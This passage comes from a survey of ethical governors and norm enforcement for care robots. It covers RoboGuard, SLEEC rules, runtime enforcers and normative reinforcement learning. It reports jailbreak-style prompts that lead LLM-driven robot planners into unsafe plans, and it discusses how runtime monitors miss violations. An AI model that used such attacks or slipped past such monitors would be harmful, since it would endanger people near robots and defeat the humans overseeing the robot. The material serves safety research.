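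They ran five experiments, again with two Nao robots, and reported one representative trial of each. The robot followed Asimov's laws in all five. In the first rescue, the layer's estimates of the walking times were wrong, so the robot reached the human from the side instead of standing in the way. It still stopped the human, because the layer corrected the plan about once a second.

To make interception more robust, Bremner and colleagues added a rule that when the human is still far from danger, the robot should choose the interception point where it would wait longest. With this rule the robot reached the human's path in time, but it stopped the human much closer to the danger. They had also reduced the safety distance from 1.5 metres to 1 metre so that the rule could work in the small arena. The longer wait protected against timing errors but left less room for any other kind of error.

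The added options came from a shortcut written for one situation, a person walking towards a dangerous object. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't generalise, and they suggest a learning method that would search for options more widely. Until such a method works, a robot can propose only the kinds of help that its designers thought of, so for room 12 it could propose calling through the door only if a designer had thought of that.

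### Learned judgement and written constraints

The early governors required someone to reduce ethics to a few distances or formulas. Language models can judge a much wider range of situations, and newer governors use them in two very different ways.

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, let a small language model make the ethical judgement itself. They trained it on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. Given the description of a robot arm's next task, the model returns a probability p that the task is unacceptable, and the governor computes a risk:

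R = 0.6p + 0.2(uncertainty) + 0.2(variance)

The uncertainty is 1 minus the larger of the two class probabilities, and the variance measures how far apart those probabilities are. If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose instead of doing the task.

With only two classes, the formula's two extra terms depend only on p, and R always rises with p. Any threshold on R is therefore equivalent to some threshold on p, so the governor would make the same decisions without the extra terms.

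The model classified about 73% of validation examples correctly. It flagged 866 unacceptable actions, missed 419 (almost a third of the unacceptable actions) and raised 324 false alarms. The error on validation data rose throughout training while the error on training data fell, which suggests that the model was memorising examples. The governor missed more unacceptable actions than it wrongly flagged acceptable ones, so it does not fit Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut's description of it as a conservative filter, which should miss few dangerous tasks even if it raises more false alarms.

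The governor also receives only a description of the task, without data from the robot's sensors. It therefore assigns "Place the pan on the table" the same risk whether or not a child is reaching across the table, unless the description mentions the child. The experiments used simulated arm tasks, and combining the language model with cameras remains future work.

RoboGuard uses a language model to write constraints, and leaves the decision on each plan to a conventional algorithm. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, designed it for robots whose plans come from a language model, because users can trick such planners into dangerous plans. It has two stages:

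1. A second language model, which never receives the user's request, gets general rules such as "respect privacy", a list of the robot's abilities and the robot's current map. It reasons step by step about how each rule applies to that map and writes constraints in temporal logic. For a closed bedroom it might write G(not-go to room 12).
2. An algorithm checks the proposed plan against the constraints. If the plan complies, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the algorithm substitutes behaviour that complies.

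Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone, in simulated indoor and outdoor settings. When given prompts crafted to defeat the planner's own safeguards, the robot carried out 92.3% of the unsafe plans without RoboGuard and under 2.5% with it. The robot completed every safe task with or without RoboGuard. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all the unsafe plans that resulted from 35 harmful requests.

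The 92.3% figure is for a planner under attack. When users directly asked for the harmful behaviour, the planner alone complied only 1.3% of the time. RoboGuard reduced this to 0.2%, a much smaller gain in absolute terms. The experiments provide a lot of evidence about malicious users but rather little about well-meaning users whose requests turn out to be harmful.

The second stage is proven to produce a plan that always satisfies the constraints. The proof doesn't cover whether the constraints capture what the rules mean, and RoboGuard failed when they didn't. For example, the first stage sometimes had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, removing the first stage's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%, although the second stage's algorithm stayed the same.

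The constraints also depend on the map. In a trial where a user told the robot to find and hit a person, RoboGuard at first let it explore, because the map contained nobody. Once the robot had detected a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a constraint against driving to that person's location. It would write no such constraint for a person the robot failed to detect. A thud wouldn't appear on the map either, so outside room 12 the robot would have a constraint about privacy but none about a possible fall.

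### Watching after approval

A plan that is acceptable when a governor approves it can become dangerous seconds later if someone steps in front of the robot or the gripper squeezes too hard. The layer in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* therefore keeps monitoring an action after approving it. Each of the robot's skills has a record of the permissions it requires, its level of risk and whether the robot can undo it. Before a skill starts, the layer can allow it, modify it (by lowering the speed, for instance), refuse it or refer it to a person. While the skill runs, a watcher checks for violations, and a recovery manager can pause the skill, retry it or return the robot to an earlier safe state.

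The evaluation consisted of 1,000 randomised trials for each design, with a simulated arm on a mobile base. Half the trials included an attempt at an unauthorised action, and the other half included a problem during execution, such as excessive force or a person coming too close.

| | Full layer | Filters that act only before execution |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions intercepted | 96.2% | 96.2% |
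| Violations detected during execution | 61.3% | 0% |
| Violations after which the robot continued unsafely | 22.2% | 100% |
| Successful recoveries from failure | 90.7% | 32–38% |

One of the two filters imitates RoboGuard, and the other imitates AutoRT, which screens tasks against a written "robot constitution". Both intercept exactly as many unauthorised actions as the full layer because all three use the same checks before execution, and both score 0% for detection because they have no watcher. Neither result is an experimental finding. The imitation of RoboGuard repeats the initial check with slightly stricter limits on force and speed. It has no language model to write new constraints when the map changes, so the comparison doesn't show how the real RoboGuard would cope with a person who appears halfway through a task.

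The 61.3% mostly reflects a setting in the simulation. When a violation occurs, the program counts it as detected with a set probability of 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the type of environment, and the simulated watcher processes no sensor data. The four probabilities are equally common, so they average 60%. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* derives this relationship itself, and when the researchers varied the setting from zero to one, detection rose from 0% to 96.4%. The trials can test what the layer does after it detects a violation, but they can't measure how well it would detect violations on a real robot.

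The most worrying result for a care robot is that the watcher detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close. It uses the proximity signal only in the environment meant for spaces shared with people, which made up about a quarter of the trials. The 22.2% figure for unsafe continuation seems to leave out many of the ignored cases, because 38.7% of violations went undetected and the robot should have continued after roughly that many. When the researchers varied the detection setting, this gap shrank from about 20 percentage points to 4 at the level where the watcher starts to use the proximity signal. The simulated robot therefore probably continued near people more often than the 22.2% figure suggests.

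There is also a proof that no request can bypass the layer, which is the complete mediation that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted from the operating system. However, the proof assumes that the robot's hardware accepts commands only from the layer, which on a real robot depends on lower-level access controls. If the layer crashes, all actions stop by default, and *Harnessing Embodied Agents* acknowledges that this could cause failures when time is short. One example is a robot holding up a patient.

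Learned policies that turn camera images directly into movements are also a problem, because they never call a named skill that the layer could check. For robots that use these policies, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* suggests limiting the movements themselves, such as their speed or working area, but these limits would not cover norms about consent.

### Is a separate layer easier to inspect and change?

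Vanderelst and Winfield give five reasons for putting ethics in a layer separate from the rest of the robot's software. Engineers can use a standard design on many robots, check behaviour just before execution, verify the layer on its own, swap in different rules for different users, and keep a record of why the robot acted. They accept that the same functions could be spread across the robot's ordinary controller, as such functions probably are in animals.

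There is good evidence that a governor's rules can be changed to suit a new job. Ravichandran and colleagues gave RoboGuard new rules for two simulated jobs without altering the planner. In one, a disaster-response robot no longer had to respect privacy but had to keep out of first responders' way. RoboGuard let through only one unsafe behaviour across both jobs. The new rules were short English sentences, which care home staff could write.

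People with bad intentions can also make easy changes. Vanderelst and Winfield turned a helpful robot into a competitor by altering only the line of code that rated how desirable an action was. Arkin's design partly addresses this problem by keeping the laws of war in long-term memory, where any change needs the permission of two people, and the rules for a particular mission in short-term memory. A care home could protect the limit on grip force in the same way and still let a nurse adjust when the robot may knock.

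How easy a robot's ethics is to inspect depends more on the form it takes than on where it sits. The governor by Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut is as separate as any, but its ethical judgement is spread over the weights of a neural network, and its only readable rule is a threshold. Vanderelst and Winfield's formula is short and fully visible, yet they failed to predict what it would do with two people in danger. Bremner and colleagues moved away from a single score partly because it was hard for people to understand and hard to verify by model checking (an automatic search through all states of a model for a violation). Their ordered rules are easier to follow, but some of the ethics is still in the thresholds. For example, a higher threshold for danger to the robot makes it more inclined to protect itself. A planner with rules in the same form would be about as easy to read.

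An inspector also cannot tell from the rules alone what the robot will do, because the governor applies them to its own predictions. If a resident walked towards the stairs while looking out of the window, a layer that infers destinations from gaze would predict a walk to the window and would not intervene, even though its ethical rules contained no error. Keeping the governor separate from the planner helps more after an accident. The log that Bremner and colleagues call an ethical black box records the options, the predicted outcomes and the rules used to choose between them, so an investigator could find out whether the planner offered too few options, the simulation was wrong or the rule was bad. With a single learned policy, it would be much harder to separate these causes.

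An inspector could approve every decision in that log and still miss a harmful pattern. *Mechanical Conscience* criticises earlier governors for evaluating only single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far the robot's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable. A robot that pauses at an open bedroom door to check on a resident has done nothing wrong. If it pauses there forty times a day, the resident is under surveillance, but a governor that judges each pause separately would approve all forty.

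## Rules with written exceptions, enforced while the robot runs

A governor that always ranks consent first can decide what to do with the reading glasses, but a fixed ranking is too inflexible for the thud in room 12. A possible fall should probably outweigh consent if nobody answers the robot's call, but probably not if the resident shouts back that nothing is wrong. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules let people write down such conditions. Each rule has a trigger, a response and often an ordered list of exceptions, in the form "when this, then that, unless...".

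### From a principle to a rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe how to get from a principle such as privacy to a rule that a robot can follow. They want users, carers, lawyers and ethicists to take part as well as engineers. Their example is a robot that helps people dress at home, and their process has five stages:

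1. List the principles that matter for the job, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
2. Find something concrete to stand in for each principle, and match it to what the robot can do. Asking for consent stands in for autonomy, for example, and needs voice recognition or a touch screen. This stage produces simple first rules.
3. Look for ways in which each rule could violate one of the principles.
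4. Decide which principle matters more in that situation, and write an exception.
5. Check the longer rule for new problems, and go back to stage 3 if there are any.

One of Townsend and colleagues' first rules has the robot open the curtains whenever the user asks, which respects autonomy. But the user may be undressed, so an exception has the robot keep the curtains closed and explain why. A refusal could badly upset the user, so a second exception has the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. The second exception is debatable, because people in great distress may be least able to judge who can see in. Anyone can read the rule and object to it, though. Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure they have listed every exception, and they suggest stopping when another round would add no confidence.

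### Which exception wins

A rule with two exceptions is ambiguous until someone defines "unless". Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) translate the rules into ordinary logic in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that she attends if she isn't in Rome. It leaves open what happens if she is, since she might join remotely. The words "in which case" introduce what happens then, so "A unless B, in which case C" becomes (not-B → A) ∧ (B → C), where ∧ means "and".

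For a rule with the trigger C₀, the response O₀ and two exceptions, C₁ and C₂, with their own responses, Troquard and colleagues place each exception inside the one before it:

- C₀ ∧ not-C₁ → O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ not-C₂ → O₁
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂

On this nested reading, the robot works down the list and stops at the first exception that is false, so a later exception has no effect unless all the earlier ones hold. A footnote gives a different way to place the brackets, which would let C₂ override everything before it, whether or not C₁ is true.

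Researchers at the University of York use that other reading in their SLEEC language. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the outermost true exception determines the response. In a plain list, this is the last true exception. In *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023), the second exception in the curtain rule likewise overrides both the response and the first exception.

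The original curtain rule doesn't show this disagreement, because both readings open the curtains for a user who is dressed but highly distressed. The nested reading falls back on the default, and the other reading applies the last exception. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the robot also warns a distressed user. The paper's text selects the last exception whose condition holds, so a dressed, distressed user gets the warning. Its formula also requires the earlier exceptions to hold, so that user gets no warning.

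### SLEEC@run.time

SLEEC@run.time, the enforcer that *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes, follows the nested reading. Its example is a humanoid robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. The system divides situations into three regions:

- **Ethics-respectful:** no rule applies.
- **Ethics-critical:** at least one rule applies, and the robot can return to the respectful region by carrying out the resulting obligations.
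- **Ethics-disregarding:** there is no way back, because the rules are missing or incomplete or because the robot doesn't carry out its obligations.

The term "critical" is broad. One rule applies whenever a patient is ready to eat, so serving lunch on time counts as responding to a critical state. The respectful region also depends on the assumption that the rules are complete. A robot that obeys a bad rule still ends up in that region.

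The enforcer runs in a loop that engineers call monitor, analyse, plan, execute:

1. The monitor turns sensor data into true-or-false conditions.
2. When a condition changes, the enforcer runs the rule model. This is an abstract state machine, a formal description of the rules that a computer can also execute, and it tests all the rules in parallel.
3. The model returns the robot's obligations, with any delays, deadlines or fallbacks.
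4. The executor passes the resulting tasks to the robot's behaviour manager, which schedules the robot's work and gives these tasks priority over whatever it had planned.

The robot must first reach a stable point where it can safely change what it is doing. The enforcer therefore decides what the robot must do and leaves the robot's own software to decide how and exactly when. This control is weaker than complete mediation because the enforcer reacts to conditions and doesn't inspect each action the robot starts by itself. However, staff can replace the rules while the robot is running by uploading a new model. Designers can also set requirements that the model must always meet, such as never ordering the robot to open and close the same door at once.

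Casadei and colleagues put the exceptions inside the robot's tasks instead. Each task has a default version and one for each exception, and a manager in ROS switches between them as conditions change. This is closer to designing the norm into the robot's behaviour, since no outside component has to interrupt the task, but a programmer has to write every version. Casadei and colleagues describe the design but report no experiment.

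### The patient who finished every repetition

The exercise rule for the rehabilitation robot applies during training, when the patient isn't exercising. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

- If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they want to continue.
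- If they have a physical problem from the exercises, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The table works through every combination. In each row, the patient has stopped exercising.

| Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical problem | Nested reading | Last true exception wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next exercise | Next exercise |
| No | No | Yes | Next exercise | Alert nurse |
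| No | Yes | No | Next exercise | Ask patient |
| No | Yes | Yes | Next exercise | Alert nurse |
| Yes | No | No | Encourage | Encourage |
| Yes | No | Yes | Encourage | Alert nurse |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask patient | Ask patient |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alert nurse | Alert nurse |

Under the nested reading, the robot alerts a nurse in only one of the four rows with a physical problem. If a patient has hurt their shoulder but completed every repetition, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise.

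SLEEC@run.time's designers deliberately ordered the exceptions so that the robot offers encouragement before it considers physical problems. They want the robot to distinguish a lack of motivation from an injury and avoid needless interruptions. They add that the robot's ordinary mission software should handle severe physical problems, outside the SLEEC rules.

The first part of this reply explains why the robot encourages a patient who has stopped early, but it doesn't account for the patient with the hurt shoulder, who did everything the robot asked and plainly doesn't lack motivation. The second part leaves the most serious cases to the software that the ethical layer is supposed to constrain. It could also fail in practice, because the behaviour manager gives the enforcer's tasks priority. If the mission software stops the session because of chest pain, the patient is no longer exercising,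 so the rule may trigger an order to start the next exercise a minute later.

The same problem affects the rule for patients who aren't ready at mealtime. The robot reminds them to eat unless they are asleep. If they are asleep, it gently wakes them, and it alerts a nurse if it can't do so within five minutes. If they are in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse. Under the last exception, it alerts a nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar. On the nested reading, that exception applies only to a patient in REM sleep, so a patient who is awake and at the same risk just gets a reminder to eat. That may be enough in a mild case, but low blood sugar can make people too confused to act on a reminder.

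Letting the last true exception win would fix both of these cases but break others. In the third row of the table, a patient who needed encouragement but then finished the set would get a question instead of the next exercise. The rule for serving meals also works better with nested exceptions. If a patient wants something outside the diet, the robot explains why they should stick to it and serves the planned meal. If that patient is also particularly distressed, or has exercised enough to allow a change, the robot serves an approved alternative instead. A distressed patient who is happy with the planned meal should still get it. A plain list of "unless" clauses doesn't distinguish exceptions that refine the one before them from emergencies that should override everything.

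### What 750 correct answers measure

The rehabilitation robot has nine rules with 23 clauses, counting the defaults. SLEEC@run.time's designers interviewed a convenience sample of four academics about the rules, but no nurses or patients. All four work in fields related to computer science and have published on SLEEC rules. The academics generally found the rules correct and effective, and the designers adopted the changes they suggested.

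The published rule for starting a session still contains a mistake, although three of the four experts had helped to revise that rule or its companion rules. If a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask whether it may leave the door open. Under the final exception, however, the robot does nothing if it hasn't asked, so it never asks and the session never starts. The exception was presumably meant to apply when the robot has already asked.

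In the main test, which used random values in place of the robot's perception, the obligations matched the expected ones in all 750 cases. The expected answers came from the same rules and nested reading, so "next exercise" counted as correct for the patient with the hurt shoulder. The result is good evidence that the software applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules are right.

The enforcer was also fast. On average, an obligation reached the robot 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds, and the rest went to communication and bookkeeping between programs on a small robot and a separate workstation. These delays are fine for a robot that talks and displays exercises, but they exclude the time the robot needs to reach a stable point and carry out the task.

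In tests of SLEEC@run.time with 110 artificial rule sets of up to 1,200 clauses, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. With about 300 clauses it was still under 300 milliseconds. The largest published set that the designers found has 39 rules and about 58 clauses, and a set of similar size took about 15 milliseconds. Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. SLEEC@run.time solves an easier problem because every condition already has a value when it evaluates the rules.

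They also ran the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot from PAL Robotics. ARI displayed an exercise and, when the conditions were met, asked on its screen whether the user wanted to rest, stop or continue. Time limits don't work on ARI yet, so it can't apply the one-minute rest or the five-minute deadline for waking a patient.

### Finding bad rules before the robot runs

The York researchers concentrate on checking rules in advance. Getir Yaman and colleagues built SLEECVAL, a tool that compares rules in pairs. It reports a conflict if the robot could face a situation where it can't obey both rules, and a redundancy if one rule adds nothing to the other. In the first draft of nine rules for a dressing robot, it found four conflicts and two redundancies. In one conflict, a rule required the robot to open the curtains within three seconds of a request, and another forbade it to open them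 while the user was undressed.

Checking rules in pairs can't reveal that the whole set prevents something essential. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that checks the whole set, including whether it allows harmful behaviour or blocks necessary behaviour. Calinescu and colleagues apply this method to a home-care robot with a rule that closely resembles the problem in room 12. The robot must call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but it must not call during that time if the person doesn't assent.

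An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule forbids the call when it matters most. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by limiting the exception to responsive people. The robot then needs a way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person reacts. They also shorten the ban on calling to one minute, because the original ban could stop the robot from reporting a fire.

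The method finds such problems only if someone states what the robot must always be able to do. If SLEEC@run.time had required that the robot be able to alert a nurse about any patient with a physical problem, a check like this should have exposed the flaw in the exercise rule.

### Degrees of distress

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose replacing "unless" in SLEEC rules with a chain of "if" and "else if", and replacing some yes-or-no conditions with degrees between 0 and 1.

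A chain is easier to get right, because the program acts on the first true condition and the designer can put emergencies at the top. The exercise rule would become: if there is a physical problem, alert a nurse; else if the patient did too few repetitions despite encouragement, ask what they want; else if they did too few, encourage them; else show the next exercise. This gives a sensible answer in all eight rows of the table. Assadi and Inverardi's general template can fail, though, because it puts the original rule's condition first. If that condition is the trigger, the program never reaches the exceptions. Their curtain rule avoids this by starting with "if the user is dressed".

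The user assigns scores to types of clothing, and these scores determine whether someone counts as "dressed". With a threshold of 0.8, a shirt (0.4) and trousers (0.5) are enough, but a sock (0.12) and a hat (0.11) are not. A second pair of socks does not raise the total.

"Highly distressed" takes more work. The system rates the user's blood pressure, heart rate and temperature as low, medium or high, taking age into account, and a reading can belong partly to two levels. Each combination of levels has a distress value d of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Its weight w is the degree to which the worst-fitting reading matches the combination. The overall score is the weighted average:

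D = Σ(w × d) / Σw

In Assadi and Inverardi's example, D is 0.635. The threshold is 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains for a user who is undressed.

The chosen measurements are doubtful. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate counts as fully high only above 180 beats a minute, which is the usual estimate of the maximum at that age. Someone crying in bed would rarely get near that rate, whereas a fever could raise the score of someone who is calm. The final decision is also still a yes or a no, so a tiny change around 0.6 can make the robot open the curtains. Assadi and Inverardi work through this one example and don't test the method on a robot.

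Degrees make less sense for consent to enter a room than for clothing, where people differ about how much is enough. A resident who scores 0.635 for consent hasn't clearly agreed, and the robot should ask again.

### A rule for room 12

The obvious way to write the care home's rule is to start with the prohibition and add exceptions as they come to mind:

*When the robot needs to enter a closed room, then wait outside, unless the occupant consents, in which case enter, unless there may have been a fall and nobody answers, in which case alert a nurse and enter.*

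If the last true exception takes precedence, the rule works as intended. If the exceptions are nested, the one for a fall applies only when the resident has also consented, so the robot would wait outside while a resident who hadn't consented lay unconscious. Swapping the exceptions makes things worse, because the robot could then deliver water to a consenting resident only if there had also been a fall.

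The two readings always agree if a rule has only one exception, so it is safer to write several short rules:

1. When there is a thud behind a closed door, then ask within 10 seconds whether the occupant is all right.
2. When 30 seconds pass without an answer, then alert a nurse and wait outside, unless no nurse can arrive within two minutes, in which case alert a nurse and open the door.
3. When the occupant refuses help, then stay outside and tell a nurse about the thud.
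4. When the robot needs to enter a closed room, then wait outside, unless the occupant consents, in which case enter.

Rules 2 and 4 conflict because the robot still has water to deliver. If nobody answers and no nurse is near, rule 2 requires it to open the door, but rule 4 requires it to wait. A tool like SLEECVAL should detect this conflict, and the designer can extend the exception in rule 4 to cover emergency entry under rule 2.

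The robot needs facts to apply these rules, and no tool will supply them. The resident may have taken out a hearing aid, or may answer too faintly for the microphone. The robot could also mistake a voice on the television for an answer. Someone with a head injury may tell the robot to go away, which is why rule 3 still involves a nurse. Consent also needs an expiry date because, as Calinescu and colleagues point out, it can last for days or weeks while a robot's sensors update many times a second. To follow rule 2, the robot must know where the nurses are and have a way to open the door without injuring a resident lying against it.

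The time limits are ethical choices too. If the robot waits less than 30 seconds for an answer, it will open the door on more residents who were only getting dressed. If it waits longer, a resident who has fallen spends more time on the floor.

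## Norms built into planning and learning

The main attraction of designing norms into a robot's planning or training is foresight. A run-time enforcer applies the rules for room 12 only once the robot reaches the door. Suppose the resident naps with the door closed every afternoon and the robot brings water at three. The enforcer correctly keeps the robot out, so every day it makes the trip without delivering the water. If the norm were part of its planning or training, the robot could bring the water before the nap.

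### Costs, constraints and preconditions

A planner can treat a norm as a cost or as a constraint. Grey areas on a Nav2 map add a cost to any route that crosses them. If crossing a grey patch outside a bedroom adds the same cost as 20 metres of driving, the robot will cross it whenever that saves more than 20 metres. Black areas are constraints, so the planner never routes through them, even if that leaves it with no route at all.

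In planners that work with named steps instead of floor space, a norm can be a precondition, which must be true before a plan can run. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, built SocialBot, a dialogue agent that keeps track of what people like. By default, SocialBot assumes that a person would not permit it to reveal their preferences, and it reveals one only if it can prove otherwise from what that person has said so far.

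People's statements often conflict, so SocialBot needs rules for combining them. In one example, Karli says, "You may share my medical records," but also forbids telling her husband about her prescriptions. The narrower prohibition still applies, whichever statement came first. But if Karli first permits one kind of disclosure and later forbids all disclosure, the prohibition cancels the permission. SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues that Olson and colleagues generated to cover the possible conflicts. The dialogues involved only one kind of action, sharing a preference.

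The rules compare how broad two behaviours are, but not how specific the circumstances are. Suppose a resident says, "Don't come in while I'm dressing," and a week later, "You can come in." If the software stores "while I'm dressing" as the circumstance and "come in" as the behaviour, the later permission overrides the earlier prohibition even while the resident is dressing. An obligation such as "You must share my health conditions with my children" also only permits SocialBot to tell them, and never causes it to do so.

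### A logic for rules that give way

The most useful evidence on where to put a norm comes from Emery Neufeld's work at TU Wien in Vienna, because it uses the same written norms both to filter a robot-like agent's actions and to train it. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the norms in defeasible deontic logic. "Defeasible" means that new information can overturn a conclusion. The logic has these parts:

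- Strict rules hold without exception.
- Defeasible rules normally hold, unless something stronger opposes them. "If the door is closed, entering is forbidden" would be one.
- Defeaters block a conclusion without establishing its opposite. The resident's consent can work this way, by lifting the prohibition without obliging the robot to enter.
- A priority order fixes which of two conflicting rules wins.

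An obligation follows if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger one. If two rules conflict and neither has priority, neither conclusion follows. The conflict therefore doesn't make everything obligatory, as it would in standard deontic logic.

The logic also has constitutive norms, which define when one thing counts as another. For example, a care home could add a norm that reaching an arm through the doorway counts as entering.

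Speed, a serious problem for the ethical substrate, is much less of one here. The logic has no quantifiers, and the time to reach all conclusions grows linearly with the size of the rule set. In Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, the theorem prover SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average and at most 97, with rule sets that rarely exceeded 50 rules.

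### Filtering a trained player

The agent in these experiments plays Pac-Man. It moves through a maze, earns points for eating food pellets and loses if a ghost catches it. After it eats one of two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, so an agent that follows it forgoes those points.

The agent learned to play by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and adjusting to numerical rewards. It estimates a value Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s, and picks the action with the highest value. The normative supervisor comes between the situation and the choice:

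1. It translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts.
2. The prover combines these with the norms and derives which moves are forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes those moves, and the agent picks the best of the rest.
4. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor scores each one by how many rules it satisfies and breaks, and allows only the least bad.

In the first test, in 2021, the agent without the supervisor won 87 of 100 games, averaged 1,503.5 points and ate 1.7 ghosts per game. With the supervisor, it won 92, averaged 1,211.67 points and ate no ghosts. Over 1,000 games in 2022, the supervised agent won 90.7% and ate 43 ghosts in total.

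Neufeld and colleagues proved that only two situations leave Pac-Man no permitted move: a scared ghost on each side of it in a passage, or one ghost blocking its way out of a dead end. The supervisor can choose the least serious violation in these situations, but it can't keep Pac-Man from getting trapped because it checks only the next move.

They also tried to supply foresight with an extra rule that put the power pellets off limits, since Pac-Man can eat ghosts only after eating a power pellet. The agent ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games, even though it doesn't need the power pellets to win. It had trained without the rule, so it kept choosing moves that the supervisor then blocked. Its second choice was sometimes to stand still, and it could stay there until a ghost ate it.

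### The same norms as penalties

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, moved the prover from the game to the training. After each move, the prover checks whether the move was forbidden, and the agent receives a second reward alongside its points:

R(s, a) = −1 if the norms forbid a in situation s, and 0 otherwise

The agent learns separate values for points and for compliance. It can add the two, with a weight w on compliance, or it can put compliance first and compare points only between moves with equal compliance values.

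Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't matter, because doubling it doubles every compliance value and leaves their order unchanged. Any penalty size therefore works in the ranked version. In the weighted version, however, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling w, so someone still has to find a suitable weight.

The first comparison used a maze of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost. The agents trained on 9,000 games and then played 1,000. The weighted and ranked versions learned the same behaviour, so they share a row in the table.

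| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Penalties in training | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Supervisor during play | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Neither method is satisfactory by itself. The supervisor stopped all the violations but ruined the agent's play, while training preserved the play but left one violation in every seven games. Adding the supervisor to the trained agent removed almost all of these, so they were probably avoidable at the last moment. The single ghost in the last row was an accident, as Pac-Man collided with it just as he ate the power pellet.

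Neufeld uses the example of a self-driving car to explain the supervisor's poor result. The car isn't told a road is private until it reaches it, so it has to turn back, whereas a car that had learned the rule would have taken another route. In a later paper, *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024), the road leading to the private road is one-way, so the car must break one rule or the other.

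In a larger maze with two ghosts, training had almost no advantage over supervision. The agent without norms ate 1.67 ghosts per game, the supervised agent 0.043, the trained agent 0.034 and the agent with both 0.021. All four won between 90% and 92% of their games. The difference between training and supervision is nine ghosts in 1,000 games, which could be chance. A larger maze probably offers more good alternatives when the best move is blocked. For a care robot, this suggests that a filter is tolerable in a wide building with many routes and tasks, but much worse in a corridor with one door.

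The ranked version failed completely in the larger maze. Pac-Man stayed where it started, because there it had no chance of eating a ghost.

### When every option breaks a rule

Penalties of −1 also can't distinguish a bad option from a worse one. Neufeld showed this in 2024 with a simulated merchant that collects wood and ore and carries them to market. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas. If bandits attack it there, it must negotiate, which it does by handing over its goods. The only route passes through one dangerous area.

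The trained merchant avoided one area but could not avoid the other, where it fought the bandits. Being there already broke the first norm, so fighting and negotiating carried the same penalty, and fighting let it keep its goods. A care robot trained this way would have no reason to report the intrusion if it entered room 12 by mistake.

Neufeld addresses this by counting violations. The agent first finds the actions that lead to the fewest forbidden steps in the long run, then narrows these to the ones that break the fewest norms immediately, and only then considers its reward. With this method, the merchant handed over its goods. On a different map, it chose to enter a dangerous area it could have avoided, because the detour would have forced it through two others. A filter that checks one step at a time would have sent it on the detour.

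The first criterion counts each forbidden step once, however many norms it breaks, so an agent that follows it will choose to break five norms in one step over one norm in each of two steps. It also gives every norm the same weight. Both properties are unacceptable in a care home, where gripping someone too hard is far worse than forgetting to knock.

The 2024 work also eliminated most of the time spent running the prover. A program runs the prover in advance on every combination of relevant facts and actions and stores the number of violations for each in a table. Building the table took 484 milliseconds, and using it cut training time by 99.5%. A filter or a training programme can use the same table. But each additional fact doubles the number of combinations, so 20 facts give more than a million.

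### Ranking norms when nothing is free of risk

Pac-Man's failure to move is an example of a general problem with strict rankings. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler) gives the example of a self-driving car that never leaves the garage, because its highest norm is to avoid collisions and every trip carries some risk. A care robot that ranked "never bump into a resident" above everything else would stay on its charger for the same reason.

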